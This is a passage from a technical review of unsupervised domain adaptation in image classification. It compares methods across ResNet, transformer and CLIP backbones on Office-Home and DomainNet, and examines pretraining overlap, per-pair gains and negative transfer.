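There are reasons for caution about these experiments. Each method used the settings its inventors recommended, mostly for a ResNet-50, and might need different ones on a transformer. The shared optimizer and oracle selection described earlier also affect the results. The ResNet-50 baseline was weak, too. An 18% relative gain raises its accuracy from 53.3% to 62.9%, which is still slightly below Kim and colleagues' source-only 64.4% on the same pair. The test images differ, but some of the gain may only make up for poor source training.

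Kim and colleagues tested whether the best settings for an adaptation method change with the backbone. They varied the weight of CDAN's adversarial loss from 0.05 to 5, and MCC's temperature, which softens its predictions, from 1.5 to 3.5. On Real-World to Clipart, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-XL had the same best values, as did Swin-S and Swin-L. So old settings may carry over to new backbones reasonably well, at least for these two methods on this pair of domains.

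### Older methods on large backbones

Kim and colleagues also ran five adaptation methods on two large networks pretrained on ImageNet-22K. One of them, AFN, trains the network to produce feature vectors with larger norms. They always used the photographic domain as the source, and the table gives the average over the remaining domains.

| Method | Year | Office-Home, Swin-L | Office-Home, ConvNeXt-XL | DomainNet, Swin-L | DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL |
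|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | – | 82.8 | 83.5 | 45.1 | 45.3 |
| DANN | 2015 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| CDAN | 2018 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| AFN | 2019 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| MDD | 2019 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 41.5 | 42.8 |
| MCC | 2020 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 47.1 | 45.6 |

CDAN has the highest average in every column, although MDD and MCC are newer and score higher on Office-Home with a ResNet-50. The evidence from Office-Home is weak, because CDAN leads MCC there by only 0.1 and 0.6 points. On DomainNet, CDAN leads MCC by 3.3 and 5.6 points, and MDD falls below the source-only model. Part of MCC's deficit on DomainNet comes from the rough drawings in quickdraw, where its accuracy was 3.0% and 1.9%, compared with about 11% for the source-only networks. Without quickdraw, CDAN still leads by 2.2 and 4.1 points.

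The paper also reports that all five methods reduced accuracy from Real-World to Clipart, but its table appears to have the Art and Clipart scores swapped in the source-only rows. It lists source-only Swin-L at 74.3% on Art and 83.4% on Clipart, while three other tables in the paper list the same two numbers the other way round. With the correct order, every method improved accuracy on Clipart, and CDAN improved it by 7.6 points with Swin-L and 10.6 with ConvNeXt-XL. The swap doesn't affect the averages.

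Adaptation also remained useful for recognizing bird species in paintings, where CDAN added more than 11 points for both networks. On camera-trap photographs from new places, CDAN added at most one point, and DANN lowered Swin-L's accuracy from 81.4% to 68.4%. Adaptation can therefore still help a strong backbone, but the backbone changes which methods are worth using.

### Do the gains shrink because less error remains?

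A defender of adaptation could reply that gains should be smaller when the source-only model is more accurate. Suppose a method always corrects a fifth of a model's mistakes. It would raise an accuracy of 50% to 60%, a relative gain of 20%, but an accuracy of 80% only to 84%, a relative gain of 5%. The method is equally effective in both cases, but dividing the gain by the source-only accuracy makes it look four times worse in the second.

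The natural check is to divide by the remaining error instead:

$$g_{\text{err}} = \frac{a_{\text{adapted}} - a_{\text{source-only}}}{1 - a_{\text{source-only}}}.$$

The table applies this to *UDA-Bench*'s results. The last two columns are approximate, because they start from rounded relative gains.

| Task | Backbone | Source-only | Relative gain | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
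| Art to Product | ResNet-50 | 53.3 | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| Art to Product | Swin V2-T | 72.6 | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |
| DomainNet, Real to Clipart | ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
| DomainNet, Real to Clipart | DeiT III-S | 50.8 | 10% | 5.1 | 10% |
| DomainNet, Real to Clipart | Swin V2-T | 55.5 | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |

The reply is correct for Art to Product. The best method removed about a fifth of the errors with either backbone, so the fall from 18% to 8% is due to the higher baseline, not to a weaker effect of adaptation. The reply is wrong for DomainNet, where the share of errors removed drops by nearly half. The DomainNet result deserves more weight because its test set is far larger.

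Kim and colleagues' Office-Home scores don't show whether adaptation is more effective on large networks than on small ones. CDAN removed 32% of Swin-L's errors and 37% of ConvNeXt-XL's. For ResNet-50, the reduction was 37%, 16% or 31%, depending on which of the three rows in the earlier CDAN table is used. Adaptation could therefore be about as effective on the large networks as on ResNet-50, or about twice as effective.

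If adaptation removes a smaller share of the errors on newer backbones, that doesn't prove it suits them badly. The errors that a better network still makes may be harder, and some come from wrong labels, which no method can fix. It would be better to divide the errors removed by the gap in held-out error between the source-only model and the same backbone trained on labeled target images, because that gap is the part of the error that target information could plausibly remove.

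### Pretraining on images like the task's

*UDA-Bench* also held the architecture fixed and changed only the pretraining. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 with labels on one million images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, Places-205 (scenes) and iNaturalist (wild species, including birds). They removed iNaturalist images of any species in the bird test. The table gives target accuracy without adaptation and with MemSAC, a consistency-based method from 2022.

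| Pretraining images | Bird drawings, source-only | Bird drawings, MemSAC | DomainNet, source-only | DomainNet, MemSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.2 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 50.8 |
| iNaturalist | 58.8 | 67.3 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| Places-205 | 40.8 | 54.2 | 35.1 | 41.9 |

Pretraining on iNaturalist raised accuracy on bird drawings by 8.6 points before any adaptation. On DomainNet, which mostly contains everyday objects, the same pretraining lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Pretraining on Places-205 likewise raised accuracy on scene recognition before adaptation, but adaptation lowered accuracy on that task with all three kinds of pretraining.

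The bird results also show why a total gain has no unique split. Going from a source-only network with ImageNet pretraining to MemSAC with iNaturalist pretraining adds 17.1 points. If the pretraining changes first, it adds 8.6 points and adaptation adds the other 8.6. If adaptation comes first, it adds 12.7 points and the new pretraining adds 4.4. The two improvements overlap, so each adds less when it comes second. (*UDA-Bench* attributes 12 points to the backbone and 5 to adaptation, which seems to be the second split with the figures swapped.) In both orders, adaptation adds at least as much as the better pretraining, unlike in the comparison of ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-XL.

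Better pretraining doesn't always reduce the gain from adaptation. On DomainNet, MemSAC added 9.3 points to the network pretrained on ImageNet, which was the best before adaptation, but only 4.9 to the one pretrained on iNaturalist. Many adaptation methods learn from the network's predictions on the target data, and features that separate the classes well may make those predictions more reliable.

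The labels used in pretraining seem to matter as well as the images. With three self-supervised methods, which use no labels, iNaturalist lost its advantage over ImageNet on birds. For example, with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, a source-only ViT-B scored 52.3% after pretraining on ImageNet and 49.4% after pretraining on iNaturalist.

Some of what adaptation does may not require changing the backbone. In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on the features, using labels from both domains. These classifiers were more accurate than current UDA methods on most transfer tasks. This suggests that the pretrained features often already separate the target classes, and that the source-trained classifier's boundaries are in the wrong places. However, this is an oracle result, and it is informative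 only for target images outside the training set, because a linear classifier with 2,048 features per image can come close to memorizing a few thousand labels.

### How much the unlabeled images contribute

Unlike source-only training, adaptation uses unlabeled target images, so more of them should help if the methods use them well. *UDA-Bench* tested this by giving each method 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the target images, with three random draws for each amount. The sampling used target labels to keep the class proportions constant, but training did not use the labels.

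Accuracy leveled off after adding a small share of the unlabeled target images. On DomainNet's Real to Clipart task, every method came within one point of its full accuracy with a quarter of them. Adapting from paintings to photographs took only 10% to 15%, and PMTrans on a DeiT leveled off at about 10%. Drawing images at random, without preserving the class proportions, gave similar results. Adding source labels helped far more. On Real to Clipart, using all of the source labels instead of half raised target accuracy by about 9 points on average, while using all of the unlabeled target images instead of half raised it by less than 0.5.

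The researchers suggest that the adaptation losses themselves stop benefiting from more target images. In adversarial methods, the domain discriminator's accuracy stopped rising at about a quarter of the target images. If a few images per class are enough to learn the visual style of clip art, extra images can't make the discriminator much more useful for training the backbone.

Ben-David and colleagues' theory allows the plateau, although *UDA-Bench* presents the two as conflicting. In the theory, more unlabeled images reduce the bound on target error by shrinking its sampling term, but they leave its other terms unchanged.

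The researchers ran the test on DomainNet and VisDA-2017 because they considered Office-Home too small. VisDA has about 4,600 real images per class, so a quarter is still over 1,100, far more than any Office-Home class contains. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of Office-Home's target images would be enough.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

ResNet-50 is still common in 2026 papers, including VT-DUDA and MUSE by Qi and colleagues, which both list a source-only average of 59.39%. *PAS* (2026), a method for estimating target accuracy before adapting, also includes newer backbones. Its Office-Home accuracies average 67.6% with ResNet-50 and 75.4% with DeiT-S.

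Keeping an old backbone allows a controlled comparison of methods, but the label "ResNet-50" no longer guarantees one. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) uses the same ResNet-50 as its competitors for fairness, but also uses guidance from CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The diffusion methods train a ResNet-50 on images generated by SDXL. In both cases, a second, much more heavily pretrained model contributes to the result, and a table sorted by backbone doesn't show this.

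A comparison of adaptation methods therefore needs to hold at least these things fixed:

- the exact pretrained weights, and any other pretrained model that supplies labels, features or images;
- the classifier head, image size and augmentation;
- the test images, the number of crops and the rule for choosing a checkpoint;
- the source-only baseline, which should come from the same code with the adaptation losses switched off.

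Researchers should tune settings such as the learning rate on each backbone, with the same number of trials for every method and for the source-only model. This takes a lot of compute. *UDA-Bench* used 18,640 GPU hours for its backbone experiments even with default settings, and skipped the search for better ones because it would have taken too many more. Tuning on two or three backbones would be a reasonable compromise, and would at least reveal a method whose lead depends on ResNet-50.

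## What does Office-Home measure once a model has been pretrained on web images and text?

For a model pretrained on captioned web images, average accuracy on Office-Home mostly measures how well the pretraining covers the four target domains. The model can label the target images without training on any Office-Home domain, and it often beats older adaptation methods that used source labels and target images. Adaptation still raises its accuracy by several points, but the source labels seem to account for little of that gain.

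### Classification by class name

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the usual model of this kind. It has an image encoder, either a ResNet or a ViT, and a text encoder, and both output vectors of the same length. Alec Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs. Take a batch of $B$ pairs, and let $v_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $u_i$ the vector of its caption. Half of the training loss is

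$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(v_i, u_j)/\tau)}.$$

This half of the loss is a classification loss in which the classes for each image are the $B$ captions in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. Training therefore moves an image's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions.

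Zero-shot classification reuses this matching. Put each of the 65 Office-Home class names into a template such as "a photo of a kettle", and let $\mu_c$ be the text encoder's output for class $c$. For an image with vector $v$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, \mu_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{65}\exp(\cos(v, \mu_k)/\tau)}.$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for "kettle", 0.28 for "bucket" and much lower for everything else. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, the probability of "kettle" is about 0.88. With a temperature of 0.1 and only those two classes, it would be 0.55. The temperature changes how confident the prediction is, but not which class the model predicts.

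"Zero-shot" means that the model has not been trained on the task's labels, but it may have seen the same kinds of objects during pretraining. CLIP, for example, has almost certainly seen many captioned images of kettles.

### Twelve pairs, four numbers

A zero-shot model has no source domain, so its accuracy on Clipart is the same whether the table calls the task Art to Clipart or Product to Clipart. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey of this work, include such a row for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Arranged by source and target, it looks like this:

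| Source | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | – | 51.7 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Clipart | 71.7 | – | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Product | 71.7 | 51.7 | – | 82.3 |
| Real-World | 71.7 | 51.7 | 81.5 | – |

Each number appears three times, so the average over twelve pairs reduces to an average over four domains:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{3(71.7 + 51.7 + 81.5 + 82.3)}{12} = 71.8.$$

CLIP averages 71.8% on Office-Home without any adaptation. SHOT, a strong image-only method, reached the same average with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, CLIP's zero-shot average is 82.4%, about a point below TVT's 83.6%.

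The zero-shot baseline is itself movable. Westfechtel, Zhang and Harada (2023), in *Combining inherent knowledge of vision-language models with unsupervised domain adaptation*, varied the text templates and the way of resizing the images, with no training at all:

| Image encoder | One template, image squashed to a square | Seven templates, squashed | One template, proportions kept | Seven templates, proportions kept |
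|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 84.2 |

The best ResNet-50 version beats the worst by 5.0 points, which is more than some published adaptation methods gain over their zero-shot baseline. The prompt can also name the domain. In *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2024) added a description such as "clipart" or "quickdraw" to the template. This raised accuracy by only half a point on Office-Home, all of it from the Product domain, but from 13.1% to 17.7% on DomainNet's rough quickdraw sketches.

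### Three ways to adapt CLIP

Prompt tuning leaves both encoders frozen and replaces the words of the template with learned vectors. In the version common in domain adaptation, the prompt for class $c$ in domain $d$ is

$$t_c^d = [U_1]\dots[U_k]\,[V_1^d]\dots[V_m^d]\,[\text{class name}_c].$$

All domains share the $U$ vectors, and each domain has its own $V$ vectors. Training fits the source prompt to the source labels and the target prompt to pseudo-labels, which are CLIP's zero-shot predictions with confidence above a threshold.

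*Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Vuong, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two prompts separately, using three labeled Office-Home domains as sources and the fourth as the target. In a simple version of the method, the target prompt averaged 48.4%, well below the zero-shot 71.4%. The source prompts averaged about 75%, and did equally well when trained without target images. Earlier methods combined both kinds of prompt at test time, which made the target prompt's poor performance hard to see. When Vuong and colleagues used the source prompts to improve the pseudo-labels, the target prompt rose to 78.1%.

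Distillation trains a network to reproduce CLIP's predictions, usually along with an ordinary adaptation loss. SWG, by Westfechtel and colleagues, is one example.

1. Compute zero-shot predictions for all source and target images.
2. Lower the temperature until the winning class has an average probability of 0.9. CLIP's raw probabilities are spread so evenly over the classes that they make a weak training signal.
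3. Copy the half of the target images with the most confident predictions into the source set, with the predicted labels.
4. Train CLIP's image encoder on the enlarged source set, adding a loss for departing from the sharpened predictions and the adversarial loss of CDAN.

Sharpening raised accuracy on Clipart to Art by 10.9 points with a ResNet-50 and by 6.2 points with a ViT-B/16. A longer version of SWG trains the model twice, using the first run's predictions to help choose the pseudo-labeled images for the second.

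CLIP-guided source-free methods also use distillation. They usually start from a network trained on the source, train it on the target using CLIP's predictions as a guide, and use the network's predictions to tune CLIP's prompt. DIFO alternates between these two steps. ProDe first corrects CLIP's predictions using predictions from the source and target models.

The table shows the Office-Home averages next to the zero-shot scores. The SWG rows are from Westfechtel and colleagues, and the rest are from the survey.

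| Method | Approach | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | no training | 71.8 | 82.4 |
| DAPL | prompt tuning | 74.5 | 84.0 |
| DAMP | prompt tuning in both encoders | 78.2 | 87.1 |
| PADCLIP | fine-tuning of CLIP's weights | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| UniMoS | small modules on frozen features | 77.9 | 86.9 |
| CMKD | distillation | 79.3 | 88.4 |
| SWG, two runs | distillation and adversarial alignment | 80.3 | 89.7 |
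| SWG, two runs, with DAPL's prompts | both | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| DIFO | source-free distillation | 79.4 | – |
| ProDe | source-free distillation | 81.1 | – |

SWG's 92.2% is higher than any Office-Home average in the 2025 survey, where the maximum is 90.2%. FFTAT reached 91.4% without a text encoder, though that figure has the problems described earlier. SWG started from zero-shot accuracies of 75.3% and 84.2%, which are higher than those in the first row, so its best ViT version gained 8.0 points rather than 9.8. Published figures for the same method vary a little. Vuong and colleagues list DAPL at 73.3% with a ResNet-50 and zero-shot CLIP at 72.0%, a gain of 1.3 points for DAPL.

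UniMoS is based on the observation that CLIP's image features contain information that its text features lack. Its extension, *Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), splits each image vector into two parts. It compares one part with the class names, passes the other to an ordinary image classifier, and combines the two predictions. In the paper's examples, the image classifier does better on visually simple objects such as chairs, while the comparison with class names does better on file cabinets.

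### How much do the source labels contribute?

Li and colleagues point out in their survey that a CLIP-based method gets nearly the same accuracy on a given target domain, such as Clipart, whichever domain supplies the labels. They take this as a sign that these methods rely too heavily on CLIP's pseudo-labels and make little use of the source domain.

One way to measure the clustering is to subtract the lowest of a target's three accuracies from the highest. The table gives this difference for results listed by Westfechtel and colleagues.

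| Method | Backbone | Uses CLIP | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-World | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | ResNet-50 | no | 13.5 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| DAPL | ResNet-50 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| SSRT | ViT-B/16 | no | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| PMTrans | Swin | no | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| DAPL | ViT-B/16 | yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With a ResNet-50, changing the source shifts CDAN's accuracy by almost ten points on average and DAPL's by about half a point. But with a ViT, PMTrans's accuracy varies almost as little across sources as DAPL's, even though PMTrans has no text encoder and gets its class labels from the source. A strong network that trains on the target images may reach similar accuracy from any reasonable source. So the small variation shows that the choice of source matters little, but source labels may still contribute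 to accuracy.

Removing the source data is a better test. Feng and colleagues froze CLIP's encoders and trained only a correction $r_c$ to each class's text vector, so that $\mu_c$ became $\mu_c + r_c$. They trained on target images with confident zero-shot predictions. Average accuracy on Art, Clipart and Product rose from 80.4% to 84.1%, including half a point from the domain description. On the same three targets, DAPL averages 81.9% with labeled Real-World photographs as the source. CMKD averages 88.0%, but that may be because it uses the source labels well or just because it is a better method.

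Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProS2T*, went further and removed the source-trained model too. They noticed that CLIP-guided methods reached similar accuracy on a target from different source models, and asked whether a randomly initialized network would do. For each target image, their method adds the network's class scores $z$ to CLIP's scores $z_v$, after bringing both to the same scale with a function $\mathcal{N}$:

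$$z_f = \mathcal{N}(z_v) + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{N}(z), \qquad \lambda(t) = \min\{1, (t/T)^3\}.$$

The pseudo-labels come from the combined scores. At the start of training, $\lambda$ is zero and the labels come from CLIP alone. The network's scores get more weight as it improves. The method also runs CLIP on two versions of each image, one squashed to a square and one cropped to keep its proportions. It combines each prediction with the network's scores and uses the more confident result. CLIP mistook a squashed calculator for a calendar, and it classified a toothbrush as a pen after cropping removed the bristles. Choosing between the two versions raised zero-shot accuracy from 76.3% to 79.0% without training.

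The full method averaged 85.4%, while six published CLIP-guided methods that start from a source-trained model averaged between 83.1% and 85.3%. Adding the two-version trick to ProDe gave 85.7%, the highest average in the comparison. Most source-free methods without CLIP, including two from 2026, scored between 71.9% and 74.4%.

A randomly initialized network averaged 85.4% on Office-Home, although no network trained from scratch on the source labels passed 16.4%. The gap probably arises because Office-Home evaluations usually score a method on the same target images it adapts to. If so, the network only has to fit good pseudo-labels for a few thousand images, and its score doesn't show that it would recognize new ones. When Zhou and colleagues removed the loss that fits those labels directly, accuracy fell to 5.7%.

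Source labels can still help CLIP. In the experiment by Vuong and colleagues, prompts trained only on labeled source images beat zero-shot CLIP by almost four points. Those images came from three domains, whereas each of the twelve Office-Home tasks provides only one labeled domain.

### Has the model already trained on the target's style?

The target domain is supposed to be unlabeled, but a web crawl contains many captioned clip-art images, and a caption is a loose label. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much CLIP's accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions depends on having such images in its training data.

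Earlier work had removed the web images most similar to the test images, and CLIP still did well. That procedure deletes near-duplicates but leaves other clip art in the same style. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned set, or more than 11 million images, by the new study's count.

The researchers started with a version of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with text, that had about 200 million images after near-duplicates were removed. They hand-labeled 19,000 of these images, plus 12,000 from the test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that preserved fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The researchers then trained classifiers to sort the whole collection and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged there. This strict threshold left 57 million natural images and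 16 million renditions, and discarded most of the collection as ambiguous.

The researchers next trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table gives the models' average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. The researchers had also removed images of the wrong kind from these test sets.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
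|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs alone don't seem to close the gap. The comparison with the random sample is imperfect because filtering also removed ambiguous images. But replacing under a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions, and that result doesn't depend on the ambiguous images.

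Training on natural images helps somewhat with renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. The best overall mixture is less certain. In the paper's text, the recommended ratio is one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse, so only equal numbers of each fit both versions.

These tests didn't include Office-Home, but DomainNet's clip art and paintings are similar to Office-Home's Clipart and Art. Office-Home's pictures also came from the web, so some of them could be in a web-scale training set. Going from photographs to clip art is therefore hardly a change of domain for CLIP.

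### Images that pretraining covers badly

Even within a familiar style, CLIP may have learned some images much better than others. In their study of large-scale pretraining, Teterwak and colleagues measured this by the similarity between an image and its class name before fine-tuning, a score they also used to find wrong labels. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbor in LAION-400M did. Having a similar picture in the training data apparently isn't enough if the model didn't connect it with the right words.

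After discarding the lowest-scoring images and a few with very high scores, which often had the class name written in the picture, they split the rest at a similarity of 0.21. They fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder on three labeled domains and tested it on the fourth. This is domain generalization, not adaptation. The Office-Home averages were:

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
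|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 88.9 | 48.1 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.1 | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| VL2V-SD | 91.4 | 56.6 | 88.3 |
| CLIPood | 90.9 | 63.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on labels from all four domains | 88.5 | 61.9 | 86.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so the model lost some of what it already knew while learning from the source domains. VL2V-SD and CLIPood limit that loss by keeping the model close to the original CLIP. They tie on the full dataset, but CLIPood scores 7.3 points higher on the poorly aligned images. This difference barely affects the overall average because, judging by the scores, only about one image in ten is poorly aligned.

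Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize. The Office-Home results support this only in part. The zero-shot gap between the poorly aligned images and the others is almost guaranteed, because the images were split by the same measure that zero-shot classification uses. CLIPood gained 15.8 points over zero-shot on the poorly aligned images and only 2.0 on the others, so it did learn something where CLIP was weak. On both groups, it also beat the model trained with target labels. Many of the poorly aligned images may just be hard, and in an automated comparison they tended to show a small object in a busy scene, such as a bed in a decorated child's room.

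The conclusion fits other datasets better. On poorly aligned camera-trap photographs of animals, CLIPood scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained with target labels. The higher score shows that the images can be recognized with the right training, which neither CLIP's pretraining nor the source domains supplied.

### Does it matter to a user?

Someone who needs to sort clip art has little reason to care whether a model generalized to clip art or trained on it. On this view, collecting many kinds of images in advance is a legitimate route to robustness, and probably the most effective one known. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that CLIP's pretraining data already contains many source domains, which greatly reduces the need for a separate source domain. Zero-shot classification also avoids much of the difficulty of choosing settings because there is no training run to tune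 or checkpoint to select, although someone could still choose prompts by looking at the target labels.

I would accept this reply as far as accuracy on Office-Home's own kinds of image is concerned.

A pretrained model has difficulty with images unlike anything common on the web. In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, the zero-shot model scored 85.4% on Office-Home but 33.2% on the full set of camera-trap photographs, where training with target labels gave 92.4%. Broad pretraining makes a model robust to the domains it covers, and Office-Home's four domains are all easy to find online.

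The reply also doesn't support claims about adaptation methods. If a method built on CLIP reaches 84.0% on Office-Home, the user gets a model with that accuracy on those images, but the method itself added only the improvement over zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder, prompts and image resizing. DAPL with a ViT-B/16 scores 1.6 points above the survey's zero-shot baseline, but slightly below the 84.2% that Westfechtel and colleagues got from better templates and resizing alone.

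## What does averaging over twelve pairs hide?

A gain in the Office-Home average can come mostly from one target domain, and the average can rise even if adaptation made the model worse on some pairs. The average also hides classes that the model rarely gets right, and papers usually report it without an error bar. Many papers report all twelve accuracies, so readers can at least check how evenly a gain is spread across the pairs.

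### Where the gains fall

The table below gives the source-only accuracy on each pair and the change in percentage points with each of three adaptation methods. The results come from the re-run by Musgrave and colleagues, in which every method used the same ResNet-50 training and oracle selection.

| Pair | Source-only | DANN | AFN | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art to Clipart | 43.3 | +8.3 | +4.4 | +12.7 |
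| Art to Product | 69.1 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Art to Real-World | 75.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| Clipart to Art | 57.1 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +9.5 |
| Clipart to Product | 67.9 | −1.0 | −3.4 | +6.9 |
| Clipart to Real-World | 67.5 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +7.3 |
| Product to Art | 59.5 | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Product to Clipart | 41.7 | +6.6 | +0.8 | +11.9 |
| Product to Real-World | 77.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +4.4 |
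| Real-World to Art | 69.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Real-World to Clipart | 45.0 | +10.5 | +4.7 | +11.6 |
| Real-World to Product | 77.5 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Mean | 62.6 | +3.1 | +1.1 | +7.2 |

Source-only accuracy ranges from 41.7% to 77.5%, so hardly any pair is close to the mean of 62.6%.

DANN raises mean accuracy by 3.1 points, but 69% of its total gain comes from the three pairs with Clipart as the target. On the other nine pairs, it adds 1.3 points on average and lowers accuracy on two. AFN's gain is even more concentrated, with 77% coming from the pairs with Clipart as the target. It adds an average of 0.3 points on the other nine and lowers accuracy on three of them.

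Some of this imbalance is expected, because Clipart has the most errors to correct. It accounts for 38% of all source-only errors, so a method that removed the same share of errors everywhere would get 38% of its gain there. MCC comes close, at 42%. DANN removes 15% of the errors on Clipart but only 4% elsewhere. The average gain of 3.1 points from DANN is therefore a poor guide both for someone adapting to clip art, who can expect about 8.5, and for someone adapting to ordinary photographs, who can expect about 1.3.

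### The same breakdown for transformers

Sun and colleagues reported accuracy on all twelve pairs for a source-only ViT-B/16, the same network with adversarial alignment, and SSRT, their full method. In 2026, Qi and colleagues reported the same for SSRT trained with MUSE's generated images. The first three columns below give gains over a source-only model, and the last gives the gain from adding MUSE to SSRT.

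| | DANN, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ViT-B/16 | SSRT, ViT-B/16 | MUSE added to SSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Clipart | 8.5 | 14.9 | 22.9 | 3.8 |
| Product | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Real-World | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean gain | 3.1 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Share of the gain from Clipart | 69% | 67% | 57% | 35% |
| Clipart's share of the errors before | 38% | 48% | 48% | 41% |
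| Pairs made worse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial alignment gets about two thirds of its gain from Clipart with either backbone, so the imbalance seems to come more from the method than from the network. SSRT's gain is a little more even. MUSE's gain is smaller but the most even of the four, and Clipart's share of it is slightly below Clipart's share of the errors.

The mean can hide losses on individual pairs, as the results for MUSE's competitors show. Adding images from Terra, the earlier diffusion method, raises SSRT's mean by 0.15 points but lowers accuracy on four of the twelve pairs, including a 2.0-point drop on Art to Clipart. Adding DCDM's images raises the mean by 1.1 points but lowers accuracy on two pairs. None of these drops is negative transfer, because SSRT starts far above the source-only model, but a user with one of those pairs would have done better without the extra images.

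### Negative transfer in numbers

The full re-run covers 29 methods and combinations on twelve pairs, for a total of 348 results. In 92 of them (26%), accuracy is lower than the source-only model's. Many of these come from methods with a poor average, but 12 of the 22 methods whose average beats the source-only model also lose accuracy on at least one pair. CORAL, which matches the covariances of source and target features, gains 0.6 points on average but loses accuracy on five pairs.

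The losses cluster on certain pairs. Of the 29 methods, 17 do worse than the source-only model on Art to Real-World and 16 do worse on Clipart to Product, but only two do worse on Real-World to Clipart. Every method is compared with the same source-only result on the same images, so the losses on a pair are not independent, and one lucky baseline would produce several apparent losses at once. The numbers are also optimistic because the oracle selection uses target labels, and someone without those labels would probably see more losses.

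The comparison table in the MUSE paper gives a partial check, since it has its own scores for DANN and a source-only ResNet-50. In that table, DANN gains 5.9 points on average and again loses accuracy on two pairs, Art to Real-World and Art to Product. The re-run also has a loss on Art to Real-World, but on Art to Product it has a gain of 1.4 points where the MUSE table has a loss of 4.6. On Clipart to Product, the re-run has a loss of 1.0 and the MUSE table a gain of 5.1. So negative transfer on a particular pair can depend on the code and settings as much as on the method.

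Whether negative transfer shows up also depends on how good the source-only model is, because a weak baseline hides it. Adversarial alignment made none of the pairs worse for Sun and colleagues' ViT-B/16, but it made five worse in the TVT experiments, which started from a stronger baseline.

### How much is chance?

Even if a model's training were perfectly repeatable, its score would depend on which pictures happened to be in the dataset. The estimates here are original calculations from the domain sizes, not published figures. Let $p$ be the accuracy, taken to be the same everywhere, and $n_t$ the number of images in target domain $t$. Each target image appears in three tasks. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's being right about an image in one of those tasks and in another, the standard error of the average is

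$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{A}) = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}\sum_t \frac{p(1-p)}{n_t}}.$$

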